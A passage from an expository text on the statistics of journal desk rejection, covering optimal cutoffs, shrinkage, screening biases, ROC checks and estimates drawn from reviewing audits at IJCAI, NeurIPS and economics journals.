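They propose having twenty people judge a short summary of each paper, then giving full reviews only to the leading papers. In their simulation, this finds 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% when every paper gets three full reviews. By their earlier figures, it also takes 57% as much expert time. They assume that people judge a summary about as well as a whole paper, which the low agreement over abstracts at the neuroscience conference gives some reason to doubt.

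A journal can also reduce the work by giving second readings only to papers near the cutoff, since a second reader seldom changes the decision on the others. In the running example with r = 0.3, a second reading of all 1,000 papers saves 75 units. About 358 of those papers get a first score within half a standard deviation of the cutoff, or between 45.9 and 55.9 on the 100-point scale. Rereading only these and deciding on the average of the two scores saves 57 units, which is three-quarters of the benefit for little more than a third of the work.

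Künzli and colleagues chose a different rule for their journal. An editor who wants to send a paper to review now asks a second editor to challenge that choice, but an editor who wants to reject a paper does not. They explain that rejections, at 70% to 90% of submissions, are too numerous to check. The second editor nearly always makes the final decision, so in practice they can veto sending a paper to review.

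A veto can waste most of what the second reader knows. In the running example, suppose both editors use the single-reader cutoff and a paper needs approval from both. The second editor reads 533 papers and rejects 160 bad ones, but also 25 good ones, for a net saving of only about 10 units. If only 10% of submissions were good, the veto would raise the loss slightly, from 442 to 449 units on 1,000 papers. In the running example, averaging the two scores for the same 533 papers would save 43 units. If the editors prefer to keep the veto, each should be more lenient. With both cutoffs at about 47.5, the saving is about 40 units, although the second editor has to read about 660 papers.

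Rechecking only the papers that pass cannot rescue a good paper that the first editor has rejected. In Künzli and colleagues' study of 30 submissions, four papers that the journal desk-rejected had appeared in other journals by December 2025, two of them in journals with a higher impact factor. A journal's impact factor is weak evidence of a single paper's quality, and the journal may have been right to decline all four. But only a second reading of borderline rejections could have changed those decisions.

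## When quality is graded or the signal is not normal

So far we have assumed that every paper is either good or bad, and that the signals for both kinds follow normal curves of the same width. Real papers range from hopeless to excellent, and real signals can have differently shaped distributions. When quality is graded, the best cutoff depends heavily on whether a wrong decision about a borderline paper is as bad as one about an excellent or hopeless paper. The shape of the signal's distribution usually matters less, but for some shapes no single cutoff is the best rule.

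### Estimating quality from a noisy score

Let quality q be normally distributed across submissions, with mean m and standard deviation τ. The editor sees x = q + e, where e is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, unrelated to quality. The reliability of the signal is the share of its variance that comes from quality:

R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

To find what a score says about quality, multiply the height of the quality curve at q by the height of the noise curve at x − q. The product is proportional to

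exp[−(q − m)²/2τ² − (x − q)²/2σ²]

The exponent is quadratic in q, so the editor's belief about the paper is another normal curve. Completing the square gives its mean and standard deviation:

estimated quality = m + R(x − m), with standard deviation τ√(1 − R)

The estimate of a paper's quality is closer to the average than its score is, which statisticians call shrinkage. If quality averages 50 and a paper scores 70, its estimated quality is 60 when R = 0.5 and only 55 when R = 0.25. The editor has to discount a high score because it tends to reflect both a good paper and a favorable error.

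If two readers' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of a single reading. If they share some errors, the reliability is lower than this correlation. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* cites a study of 4,000 grant proposals to a British research council in which correlations between reviewers were as low as 0.2, and readers of conference papers agree about as weakly. The reliability R of a quick read is therefore probably closer to 0.25 than to 0.75.

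Shrinkage also makes bias at the desk harder to detect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers a gate that adds b to the scores of one group and subtracts b from the scores of another. Suppose an editor unknowingly gives papers from famous universities 3 extra points and marks everyone else down by 3. A paper from the disfavoured group then needs an unbiased score 6 points higher to reach the cutoff. If both groups have the same average quality, the disfavoured group's papers at the cutoff are better by only 2bR on average, or 1.5 points when R = 0.25. A journal that compared how papers near the cutoff later fared would see only a quarter of the bias.

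It might even see no gap if the groups' average qualities differ. The gap then becomes 2bR + (1 − R)(μ_D − μ_F), where μ_D and μ_F are the mean qualities of the disfavoured and favoured groups. If the disfavoured group averaged 2 points lower, the gap at R = 0.25 would be 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, even though the bias is unchanged.

### Fixed costs or proportional stakes

With graded quality the editor has to choose a bar, q₀, above which a paper is worth reviewing. The simplest extension of the earlier model keeps the two costs fixed. Rejecting any paper above the bar costs C_R, however far above it is, and passing any paper below the bar costs C_A. The editor should then pass a paper if its chance of being above the bar is at least p*. From the normal belief just derived, that chance is

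Φ([m + R(x − m) − q₀] / [τ√(1 − R)])

Setting it equal to p* and solving for x gives the best cutoff:

x* = m + [(q₀ − m) + τ√(1 − R) Φ⁻¹(p*)] / R

Alternatively, the stakes may be proportional to the distance from the bar, so that passing a paper 10 points below it does ten times as much harm as passing one a single point below, and likewise for rejecting papers above it. The expected gain from passing is then proportional to the estimated quality minus q₀, and the editor should pass a paper when its estimated quality is at least q₀:

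x* = m + (q₀ − m) / R

Researchers in educational testing, where an examiner must decide who has mastered a subject, have studied both versions. van der Linden and Mellenbergh, in *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function*, describe how to compute the cutoff when losses grow in a straight line. van der Linden, in *Decision models for use with criterion-referenced tests*, covers fixed, linear and S-shaped losses.

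The two rules can give very different answers. In the table, quality again averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The bar is 58.4, which 20% of submissions exceed, and p* is 1/7, as in the running example.

| Reliability R | Cutoff, fixed costs | Rejected, fixed costs | Cutoff, proportional stakes | Rejected, proportional stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46.7 | 43% | 83.7 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 51.7 | 55% | 66.8 | 88% |
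| 0.75 | 54.1 | 64% | 61.2 | 83% |
| 1 (no noise) | 58.4 | 80% | 58.4 | 80% |

As the signal improves, the editor with fixed costs rejects more papers and the editor with proportional stakes rejects fewer, because both move towards rejecting exactly the 80% that fall below the bar. With no signal, the editor with fixed costs passes every paper, as in the two-class model. The editor with proportional stakes rejects every paper, because the average paper is 8.4 points below the bar.

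Uncertainty helps a paper under fixed costs, because a mediocre estimate with a wide margin of error still leaves a fair chance that the paper is above the bar. At R = 0.25 the editor passes papers whose estimated quality is up to 9.2 points below the bar, and at R = 0.75 only up to 5.3 points below. Under proportional stakes the decision depends only on the estimate, regardless of its margin of error. Weak signals shrink the estimates towards 50, so few estimates reach 58.4.

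The two formulas differ only because the costs are unequal. If both errors had the same fixed cost, p* would be 1/2, Φ⁻¹(p*) would be zero, and the formulas would be identical.

Neither version describes a journal very well. Reviewers spend about as much time on a hopeless paper as on one that just misses, so the cost of a wrongful pass is roughly fixed. The cost of a wrongful rejection surely grows with quality, since some papers are worth far more than others. To combine the two, we can keep C_A at 1 and let C_R rise in proportion to a paper's distance above the bar, with an average of 6. The best rule then rejects 51%, 63% and 71% of papers at the three noisy levels in the table. These rates are 7 or 8 percentage points higher than with fixed costs, because the papers most at risk of wrongful rejection near the cutoff tend to be only slightly above the bar, so rejecting them loses little.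 They are still far lower than under the proportional rule.

With fixed costs, the two-class formula rejects nearly the same share of papers as the graded rule. Splitting graded papers at the top 20% gives a separation of d = 1 when R is about 0.28. At that R, the two-class formula rejects 47% of papers and the graded rule rejects 45%. At R = 0.75, both reject 64%. An editor who accepts fixed costs therefore loses almost nothing by treating papers as simply good or bad, but the choice between fixed and proportional stakes deserves much more thought.

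### An editor who screens out the lower half

Two political science journals had similar acceptance rates in 2014 but different desk-rejection rates. *International Studies Quarterly* desk-rejected 46.2% of its submissions and accepted 8.9%, while the *American Journal of Political Science* desk-rejected 20.7% and accepted 9.6%. Esarey (2017), in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, used a simulation to ask whether such differences affect what gets published.

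The simulation has 50,000 papers and 500 readers. Each reader ranks every paper by percentile, and any two readers' opinions correlate at 0.5. Three of the readers serve as reviewers and a fourth as the editor. In the system that did best, the editor ignores the reviewers' votes, averages all four percentiles, and accepts a paper if the average is high enough. Esarey ran this system once with every paper going to review and once with the editor first rejecting every paper they had ranked below the median.

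Without desk rejection, readers gave 5.6% of the published papers an average percentile below 65. With it, the figure was 1.4%. For comparison, a majority vote of the reviewers without desk rejection gave 11.7%. (These are not terrible papers. Readers disagree, so their averages bunch towards the middle, and a paper averaging 65 still outranks about three-quarters of the others.)

Most of the drop from 5.6% to 1.4% seems to come from publishing fewer papers, not from desk rejection itself. Esarey adjusted the acceptance threshold to keep the acceptance rate near 10%, using an average percentile of 80 without desk rejection and 87 with it. Under the simulation's assumptions, about 10% of all papers average 80 or more, but only about 5% average 87 or more. The 9.64% acceptance rate given for the version with desk rejection must therefore be a share of the papers reviewed, not of all submissions.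 The journal in that version publishes about half as many of its submissions, so it can be more selective.

The desk screen hardly affects which papers get in, because the editor's opinion counts at both stages. A paper that the editor scores below 50 would need an average above 99 from its three reviewers to reach an overall average of 87, so almost every paper rejected at the desk would have failed anyway. The screen does save half of the reviewing. That is a good argument for it, but the fall in weak papers wrongly suggests a different one, that the screen improves what the journal publishes.

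Editors still desk-reject some papers that readers would have liked. With a correlation of 0.5, an editor who rejects everything below their own median rejects 5% of the papers in the top tenth by average opinion. But Esarey notes that 0.5 is higher than empirical studies usually find. At 0.2, the editor would reject about 19% of the top tenth.

Esarey puts no cost on a review, so the simulation can't show whether half is the right share to reject. (The fixed-cost rule above gives 55% at the same reliability.) It also assigns reviewers at random and assumes that authors don't adjust what they submit. Its main finding is that acceptance depends partly on luck. Under every system, a paper that readers put near the 80th percentile (the 85th with desk rejection) had roughly an even chance of acceptance.

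### When good and bad papers vary by different amounts

If papers again fall into two classes, their curves may have different widths. Good papers might well vary more, if some are conventional and immediately look good while others are strange and look poor.

Take bad papers with signals that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, and good papers with signals that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. The editor should still pass a paper when its likelihood ratio is at least k, which is 2/3 in the running example. The ratio is

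(1/1.5) exp[x²/2 − (x − 1)²/4.5]

The factor in front happens to equal k, so the condition reduces to x²/2 ≥ (x − 1)²/4.5, or 1.5|x| ≥ |x − 1|. This holds when x is at least 0.4 or at most −2. The best rule therefore sends both the promising papers and the very worst-looking ones to review, and rejects those in between.

The wider curve is higher in both tails, so a good paper is more likely than a bad one to produce an extremely low signal. Of 1,000 submissions, about 23 have signals below −2, and 4.5 of those are good. Reviewing all 23 avoids 27 units of loss and adds 18. The net gain is about 9 units, or 0.009 per submission, so an editor who ignores the lower region loses very little.

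Using the formula for equal widths with an averaged variance would put the cutoff at about zero instead of 0.4. This would raise the loss slightly, by 14 units on 1,000 papers.

If signals vary more among bad papers than among good ones, the best rule also rejects the very highest signals. With the two standard deviations swapped, the editor should pass papers between −0.3 and 3.9, because signals above 3.9 come from bad papers too often. But the extra cutoff saves only about 1.5 units on 1,000 papers, so it's hardly worth having unless the journal receives many polished fakes.

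Unequal widths can also remove the cutoff altogether, whereas with equal widths a bad enough signal always justifies a desk rejection. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) proves that when two normal curves have different variances, a finite best cutoff exists only if an additional condition holds. In the example with widely varying good papers, the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.45. If a wrongful rejection cost more than about 9 units, k would be below 0.45 and no signal would justify a desk rejection.

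An editor probably shouldn't send the worst-looking papers to review on the strength of two fitted curves. The lower region depends on the far tails of the distributions, where an editor has almost no data. On an ROC curve, it appears as a hook where the curve dips below the diagonal, so a very lenient cutoff passes a larger share of bad papers than of good ones. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, a paper on medical imaging, cites an observation by Pan and Metz that such hooks don't appear in curves fitted to reliable data. This suggests that the hooks are usually artefacts of the normal model. Strange but good papers may exist, but an editor would do better to look for signs of them directly.

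A single cutoff is certain to be the right kind of rule if the likelihood ratio never falls as the signal rises. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection under Scale Mixtures of Skew-Normal* (2026) points out that the property can fail when the two groups differ in spread, skewness or tails. If the groups differ mainly in their averages, the ratio is often close enough to monotone for a single cutoff to work where their distributions overlap, which is where most papers near the cutoff are.

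When the signal is not normal, Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, recommend classifying by the likelihood ratio instead of the raw score. They propose estimating the ratio with smoothed curves, which doesn't require either group to be normal but does require enough papers from each group to draw the curves.

### When a higher bar lets through worse papers

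Raising the cutoff usually lets fewer papers through and raises their average quality. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, show that average quality may not rise, even when the scores are unbiased.

Their example is a journal, and Liang repeats it in a chapter on what makes a high signal good news. True quality is C+ for 10% of papers, B− for 40%, B+ for 40% and A− for 10%. Referees get the grade right with probability 0.8, and otherwise give a grade two steps too high or two steps too low, with probability 0.1 each. The editor sees only the referees' grade. For averaging the true grades, C− counts as 1 and each step up adds 1, so B+ is 6 and A− is 7.

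| Lowest grade the editor passes | Share of papers passing | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| B+ | 49% | 6.0 |
| A− | 13% | 6.7 |
| A | 5% | 6.2 |
| A+ | 1% | 7.0 |

Raising the cutoff from A− to A lowers the average quality of the papers that pass from nearly A− to little better than B+. No paper in the pile is worth an A. The 4% of papers graded A are all B+ papers that were graded too high, while those graded A− really are A− papers. There are four times as many B+ papers as A− papers, so even a small rate of error among the B+ papers produces enough misgraded papers to outnumber the few at the top. The best rule passes papers graded A− or A+ and rejects those graded A.

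Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any distribution of quality with an upper and lower limit, some form of unbiased noise can make this happen. A scoring system that is perfect except for a rare glitch illustrates the proof. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and the glitch adds or subtracts slightly more than 100 points at random. Almost all the papers that pass a cutoff just below 100 are excellent, but a cutoff just above 100 passes only papers whose scores the glitch raised, and their average quality is the same as that of all submissions.

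They also find that raising the cutoff can't lower the average as long as the cutoff stays below the mean quality minus the largest possible error, so a lenient desk screen is safer than a strict one. When the average does fall, it falls by no more than the full range of the errors.

The reversal cannot happen with normal noise. When noise is added to quality and independent of it, the monotone likelihood ratio property holds if the logarithm of the noise density is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. This is true whatever the distribution of quality. The logarithm of a normal density is a downward parabola, so normal noise meets the condition. Liang lists the uniform, exponential and logistic distributions as others that meet it, and the heavy-tailed Cauchy and Pareto distributions as ones that don't.

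Even when noise is symmetric with a single peak, a lower score can be better news about a paper's quality than a higher one, according to a result by Chambers and Healy that Liang describes. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, uses this to strengthen Lagziel and Lehrer's result. Lowering the cutoff can improve the whole distribution of quality among passing papers, not just the average.

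An editor who reads carefully but occasionally misunderstands a paper produces noise with heavy tails. Suppose quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and reading errors have a standard deviation of 5 in nine readings out of ten and 30 in the tenth. A paper that scores 75 then has an estimated quality of 65.5. A paper that scores 90 was probably misread, so its estimated quality is only 56.4, slightly below the estimate for a paper that scores 60.

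Even so, this reversal would not affect most desk screens. A cutoff of 60 passes 20% of papers, with an average quality of 61.1. Raising it to 70 passes 6% and lifts the average to 62.6. The average drops only as the cutoff nears 80, where the 2% of papers that pass average 58.2. Journals that send a tenth or more of their submissions to review would still gain quality from a stricter cutoff. The reversal is a bigger risk for prizes and other selections from the very top of a ranking, where rereading the leading entries takes little work.

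Differences between editors are a more likely source of trouble at the desk. In another of Lagziel and Lehrer's examples, quality is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise is either +0.5 or −0.5. We can read this as a generous editor and a harsh one who each see quality perfectly. A cutoff at zero passes every paper the generous editor reads and none that the harsh one reads, so the papers that pass are no better on average than those submitted. Yet passing scores from −0.5 to 0 and from 0.5 to 1 would select exactly the better half. A journal that knows who read each paper can do the same more simply by giving each editor their own cutoff.

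The average quality of passing papers can also mislead an editor about noise. According to *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, when quality and noise are normal and independent and the cutoff stays fixed at the bar, more noise raises that average whenever more than about 80% of papers pass. For example, if the bar is 39.6, 85% of papers exceed it, and with no noise the papers that pass average 52.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 7.2 reduces the share passing to 80% and raises their average to 52.8. The noisier screen is worse, since it makes more mistakes and their total size is larger, but the average rises because it also rejects more of the merely adequate papers.

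Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Screening Dominance*, similarly show that adding a random two-valued error can improve a cutoff rule's results. These odd results depend on letting the number of passing papers change or on adding noise of a different shape. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* proves that when a journal fills a fixed number of review slots, scaling down the existing noise never lowers the quality of the papers chosen, whatever the distributions of quality and error.

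### Checking the curves with a plot

An editor with a set of past papers known to be good or bad can check the normal model in a spreadsheet. The editor chooses several cutoffs and, for each one, finds the share of good papers that pass, H, and the share of bad papers that pass, F. The editor then converts both shares with the inverse function Φ⁻¹ (NORM.S.INV in Excel) and plots Φ⁻¹(H) against Φ⁻¹(F).

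If both curves are normal, the points fall on a straight line. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for the Joint Assessment* gives the ROC curve for two normal groups, which for the editor becomes

Φ⁻¹(H) = a + b Φ⁻¹(F), with a = (μ_G − μ_B)/σ_G and b = σ_B/σ_G

If the slope is 1, the curves have equal widths and the height of the line at Φ⁻¹(F) = 0 is the separation d. The earlier example with widely varying good papers gives a slope and a height of 2/3. A slope above 1 means the bad papers vary more than the good ones. If a cluster of good papers has unusually low signals, the line flattens towards the upper right, because even a lenient cutoff still rejects them.

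The points at the ends are the least certain. With 50 good papers, sampling error alone can move a point at H = 0.5 up or down by about 0.35, and one at H = 0.95 by about 0.6, so a bend that depends on the last point or two is weak evidence against the model. The points are also calculated from the same papers, so several can fall off the line together.

A straight line shows that some rescaling of the scores would make both curves normal, but the raw scores themselves may not be normal. Stretching or squeezing the scale keeps the papers in the same order, so H and F don't change. Scores that bunch just below 10 on a ten-point scale can therefore still give a perfect line. To set the best cutoff, the editor can find the point on the fitted ROC curve where the slope equals k and look up the raw score that produced it.

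## Estimating the inputs from past decisions

To use the formulas, an editor needs the share of good papers, the separation and the two error costs. A journal's records give only partial information about the first two, because they include reviews only for papers that passed the desk. The journal can therefore count its wrongful passes but not its wrongful rejections. Banks have the same difficulty with loans, since they never find out whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

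The remedy is to send a random sample of desk-rejected papers to review anyway. Papers whose rejections were appealed, or later regretted by an editor, would make a misleading sample because they differ from other rejected papers.

### The audit at IJCAI 2020

The AI conference IJCAI ran such an audit in 2020, which Bessiere (2021) describes in *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase*. Seven or ten senior committee members looked at each paper for 5 to 10 minutes and voted on whether it should go to full review. An area chair then decided, either from the votes alone or after also looking at the paper.

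Of the 4,734 papers that stayed in the process to the end, the area chairs passed 2,466 and rejected 2,268. Reviewers accepted 583 of those that passed, or 24%. These counts alone are consistent with a screen that never rejected an acceptable paper, but also with one that did no better than chance, in which case reviewers would have accepted about 24% of the rejected papers too.

Bessiere drew 100 of the rejected papers at random and sent them to full review, each under a senior member and an area chair who had not screened it. Reviewers accepted 8. If that rate holds for all 2,268 rejected papers, reviewers would have accepted about 181 of them. For now, "good" means that this conference's reviewers would accept the paper.

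| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 583 | 1,883 | 2,466 |
| Rejected early | 181 | 2,087 | 2,268 |
| Total | 764 | 3,970 | 4,734 |

About 16% of the submissions were therefore good. The screen passed H = 583/764 = 76% of the good papers and F = 1,883/3,970 = 47% of the bad ones. With normal curves of equal width, the separation is

d = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) = 0.71 + 0.06 ≈ 0.78

The same numbers show what costs would justify the cutoff. It lies 0.71 standard deviations below the mean of the good papers, which is 0.33 below the midpoint. The rule c* = ln k / d gives k = e^(−0.33 × 0.78) = 0.78, and so

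C_R / C_A = (1 − π) / (πk) ≈ 6.7

IJCAI acted as if missing one acceptable paper were as bad as reviewing 6.7 unacceptable ones, though its organisers didn't necessarily believe this. They introduced the screen because they had more submissions than the committee could handle, and a shortage of reviewers makes each paper passed a greater burden. With more reviewers, they might have passed more papers, which would have implied a higher ratio.

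Bessiere also read the reviews of the eight papers. Two had clearly positive reviews. Two were borderline papers that the senior member had treated generously, and for two more, screeners and reviewers had judged different things. For the last two, the reviewers agreed on serious weaknesses, but the papers were accepted anyway. If only the first two counted as mistakes, the estimated separation would double to about 1.6. But nobody applied the same standard to the 583 other accepted papers, and some of those would presumably have failed it too.

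### How many papers to audit

With only eight acceptances in 100, the 95% sampling interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 15%, and the other estimates vary with it. The table shows this range and the ranges that larger audits would give if they also found 8%. The last column is the share of papers that the conference should pass if the costs are 6 and 1.

| Rejected papers audited | Interval for the acceptance rate | Separation | Implied cost ratio | Best share to pass |
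|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% to 15% | 0.35 to 1.2 | 4 to 11 | 34% to 83% |
| 400 | 6% to 11% | 0.56 to 0.99 | 5.3 to 8.5 | 39% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 6% to 10% | 0.64 to 0.91 | 5.8 to 7.8 | 41% to 54% |

A high acceptance rate among the rejected papers goes with low separation and a low cost ratio. After 100 audits, the conference couldn't tell whether to pass a third of its submissions or four-fifths. This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because the loss curve is flat. At either end of the interval, keeping the actual cutoff instead of the best one would add about 40 to 50 units of loss per 1,000 papers. About 400 audits would be enough for most purposes, but a journal may need several years to collect that many, and its submissions may change in the meantime.

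Auditing rejected papers also incurs a loss. At the best cutoff in the running example, about 8% of the rejected papers are good, similar to the share at IJCAI. Sending 100 of them to review gains about 47 units from the good ones and loses 92 on the bad ones, a net loss of 45. Auditing papers right at the cutoff loses nothing on average, since passing and rejecting them are equally good. A journal can therefore audit, say, one in three of the rejections near the cutoff and one in thirty of the rest, then count each audited paper as three papers in the first group and thirty in the second.

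A venue could also stop reviewing hopeless papers early. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) describes how the AI conference AAAI rejected papers in 2021 after two sufficiently confident negative reviews and assigned more reviewers only to the rest.

NeurIPS provides a second audit result, from a much more lenient screen. In 2020, according to the news site Synced (2020), its area chairs read papers lightly and picked out those they thought reviewers would not accept. Senior area chairs then checked their choices. NeurIPS (2021) reported that roughly 6% of the desk-rejected papers would have been accepted after full review. The conference dropped the screen for 2021, citing this figure and the time area chairs had spent.

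The counts in Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) allow the same calculation as for IJCAI. NeurIPS had 9,467 full submissions, of which 184 dropped out or broke the rules. It desk-rejected about 11% and accepted 1,903. The screen therefore passed about 97% of the good papers and 87% of the bad ones, which gives a separation of about 0.75 and an implied cost ratio of about 11. The two conferences set very different cutoffs, but their screeners seem to have told good papers from bad about equally well. (The 6% is a rounded figure, and without the sample size its margin of error is unknown.)

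By these numbers, NeurIPS spared its reviewers about 960 bad papers and lost about 61 good ones. Leaving out the area chairs' time, that was worthwhile unless losing one good paper is at least as bad as reviewing about 16 bad ones. So the 6% alone was a weak reason to stop desk-rejecting papers this way. NeurIPS has since grown a lot, to 21,575 submissions in 2025 according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and a screen there today might do better or worse.

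### Papers near the cutoff

The right test of a cutoff compares the break-even probability with the acceptance rate of papers next to the cutoff, because moving it slightly affects only those papers. The acceptance rate among all rejected papers is an average that includes hopeless ones no reasonable cutoff would pass. At IJCAI that average was 8%, which is below the break-even probability of 1/7 but doesn't show that the cutoff was too lenient.

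With the best cutoff in the running example, 7.8% of rejected papers are good when d = 1 and 3.5% when d = 2, but in both cases a paper at the cutoff has a 1/7 chance of being good. For IJCAI, the fitted curves give a paper at the cutoff about a 13% chance of being good, compared with an average of 8% for rejected papers and 24% for those that passed.

Bessiere's report more directly compares the area chairs' decisions with a rule that passes every paper with at least 66% yes-votes. The rule would have sent 2,592 papers to review. It would have passed 12 of the 100 audited papers, of which reviewers accepted 2, or 17%. It would have rejected 153 papers that the area chairs had passed, of which reviewers accepted 18, or 12%. Bessiere concludes that the votes alone would have done better.

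The area chairs disagreed with the votes on all of these papers, so most of them were probably near the cutoff. Their acceptance rates are close to the 13% from the curves. But 2 acceptances in 12 papers is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 45%. Even if the true rate were 12%, a sample of 12 would contain at least two acceptances about 42% of the time.

The 12 audited papers represent about 280 rejected ones, so switching to votes would have gained about 47 acceptances and lost 18, with 126 more papers to review. If one of the two accepted papers in the audit had been rejected instead, the switch would have gained about 23 acceptances, a net increase of only 5 for the same 126 extra papers. Whether the votes look better than the area chairs therefore depends on one committee's decision about one paper.

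Averages also make it hard to tell whether a screen treats groups of papers alike. IJCAI's early screen rejected 48.9% of papers in the popular areas (machine learning, vision and natural language processing) and 28.3% in the others. Of the papers that passed, reviewers later accepted 21.4% in the popular areas and 27.6% in the others. In the audit, they accepted 3 of 43 in the popular areas and 4 of 44 in the others. Bessiere infers that the popular areas had weaker submissions, not a harsher screen.

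The theory supports this reading. In the running example, an editor who holds the standard at 1/7 rejects more papers when good ones are rarer. Reducing the share of good papers from 20% to 10% also lowers their proportion among papers that pass, from 31% to 25%, and among those rejected, from 8% to 6%. IJCAI's figures differ in the same directions, although 3 in 43 and 4 in 44 are too close to count as evidence.

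Reviewers have already judged the papers just above the cutoff, so a journal that recorded the editor's scores can calculate those papers' acceptance rate without an audit. In the running example, the rate at the best cutoff is 11%, as calculated earlier for a paper at the break-even point. If the journal's cutoff is within half a standard deviation of the best one, the rate will be between about 9% and 15%. Estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 430 papers.

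A journal that assigns papers to editors at random can also estimate the acceptance rate near the cutoff by comparing a strict editor with a lenient one. Suppose the strict editor passes 40 papers in 100 and reviewers accept 12 of them, while the lenient editor passes 50 and reviewers accept 13. The lenient editor's ten extra papers produced one extra acceptance, so papers near the cutoff have an acceptance rate of about 10%. This estimate is valid only if the editors differ in strictness alone. The three editors whom Künzli and colleagues compared also differed in their impressions of papers.

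For journals that keep no scores, the time an editor took to decide might help identify close cases. In *Understanding Expert Choices Using Decision Time*, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2024) studied more than 15,000 papers that had passed the desk at four economics journals. Among those rejected after review, papers that took 100 days longer had nearly 40% more citations (about 32 log points). If desk rejections work the same way, it makes sense to audit the slow ones first, though a slow decision may only mean that the editor was away.

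### Predictions made before review

An editor can also test a screen by writing down predictions and then sending every paper to review, which reveals both kinds of error. NeurIPS (2019) tried this by asking area chairs, before they saw any reviews, to name the weakest quarter of their papers and say how confident they were in each choice. Half of the chairs replied, with 808 predictions.

Rejecting papers based on the chairs' judgement appeared safe at the highest confidence level, but it would have removed fewer than 4% of all submissions, even after allowing for the chairs who didn't reply. The organisers concluded that early rejection was unlikely to reduce the workload much without producing inappropriate decisions.

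We would expect a safe group this small if the separation were like the one at NeurIPS in 2020. With d = 0.75 and 22% good papers, only about 3% of submissions would have less than a 5% chance of being good. A screen that must almost never be wrong can therefore reject very few submissions. A journal with costs of 6 and 1 would tolerate more mistakes and reject many more papers.

The predictions may have been less accurate than this test suggests, for two reasons. Reviewers rejected 78% of all papers, so someone who picked papers at random and predicted their rejection would have been right 78% of the time. The chairs who made the predictions also handled the same papers afterwards, and may have steered them towards the outcome they expected. At IJCAI, the new chairs prevented such steering.

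Asking several editors to judge the same papers is quicker, but it measures how much they agree with each other. Primack, Regan and colleagues (2019), in *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?*, gave ten editors of *Biological Conservation* 40 manuscripts from the previous year. The journal had sent 20 of these out for review and desk-rejected the other 20, but the editors didn't know which were which. At least seven of the ten editors agreed on 29 of the manuscripts. If they had all tossed coins, we would expect that much agreement on about 14.

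On average, 70% of the editors agreed with the earlier decisions to review and 67% with the earlier decisions to reject. Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues (2019) swap these two figures in their account of the study for the publisher, but this doesn't affect what follows. If editors' impressions are normally distributed and each editor passes about half of the papers, this agreement implies a correlation of about 0.55 between two editors' impressions. That is much higher than the figures for conference reviewers. It is also surprising, because the editor-in-chief had already removed the easy cases, papers that were out of scope or of unacceptable quality.

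This agreement gives an upper limit on the separation. If the editors agreed only because they all perceived real quality, each editor's impression would correlate with quality at √0.55, or 0.74. With the top 20% of papers counted as good, the separation would then be about 1.5. The real separation could be much lower, since the editors may have shared a taste for certain topics or methods. Nobody followed the 40 manuscripts to see which editors were right.

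### What economics editors' decisions reveal

Editors can use citations to assess rejected papers without reviewing them. In *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) matched nearly 30,000 submissions at four leading economics journals to later Google Scholar citations, whether or not the papers were published. Citations have the weaknesses described earlier, but they are available for papers that the journals desk-rejected.

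Card and DellaVigna's model of the desk decision is close to the graded model with proportional stakes, applied to the logarithm of a paper's quality. The main difference is that quality depends partly on things anyone can see, such as the paper's field and its authors' publications, so the editor's noisy signal concerns only the rest. A fully optimal rule would compare the value of the option to publish with the cost of refereeing. They assume that a threshold on expected quality approximates this rule well enough.

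Among papers with similar visible characteristics, those that passed the desk later had about 75 log points more citations than those that didn't, or roughly twice as many. If half of such papers pass, the model predicts a gap of

1.6 × ρ × σ

where ρ is the correlation between the editor's signal and the unexplained part of citations, and σ is the standard deviation of that part. Card and DellaVigna estimate ρ at about 0.32, so the signal accounts for about 10% of the unexplained variation. Counting the top 20% of papers as good, this would be a separation of about 0.6. It leaves out whatever the editor learns from the authors' record and the field, and citations are a noisy measure of quality, so the editors' full separation was probably higher.

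Publication itself could have produced some of the gap, but the editors evidently did learn something from a first look. Papers rejected after review had about 60 log points more citations than desk-rejected papers, and these journals published neither group.

The study also tests whether editors hold all authors to the same standard. If editors cared only about citations, papers that passed the desk with the same predicted chance of passing should average the same number of citations, regardless of author. Papers by authors with four or more recent publications had about 100 log points more citations than papers by authors with none or one. In most comparisons, the prolific authors' desk-rejected papers had more citations than the less published authors' papers that passed.

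Prolific authors may get more citations than their work deserves, in which case the editors were right to discount them. Card and DellaVigna checked this by asking economists to compare pairs of published papers and judge what their relative citations should be. The economists would have lowered the prolific authors' relative citations by only 2% (standard error 5%), so the editors probably did set a higher bar for these authors. However, the economists could see the actual citation counts, which may have influenced their answers. Card, DellaVigna and colleagues later found, in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (2019), that when deciding on desk rejections, editors treated women more favourably than referees did, but still set a higher bar for them than citations would justify.

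The ratio of error costs implied by an editor's past decisions can be an average of several ratios. A journal may deliberately set a lower bar for newcomers to help them, but it should estimate the ratio for each group separately.

### When the reviewers are unreliable

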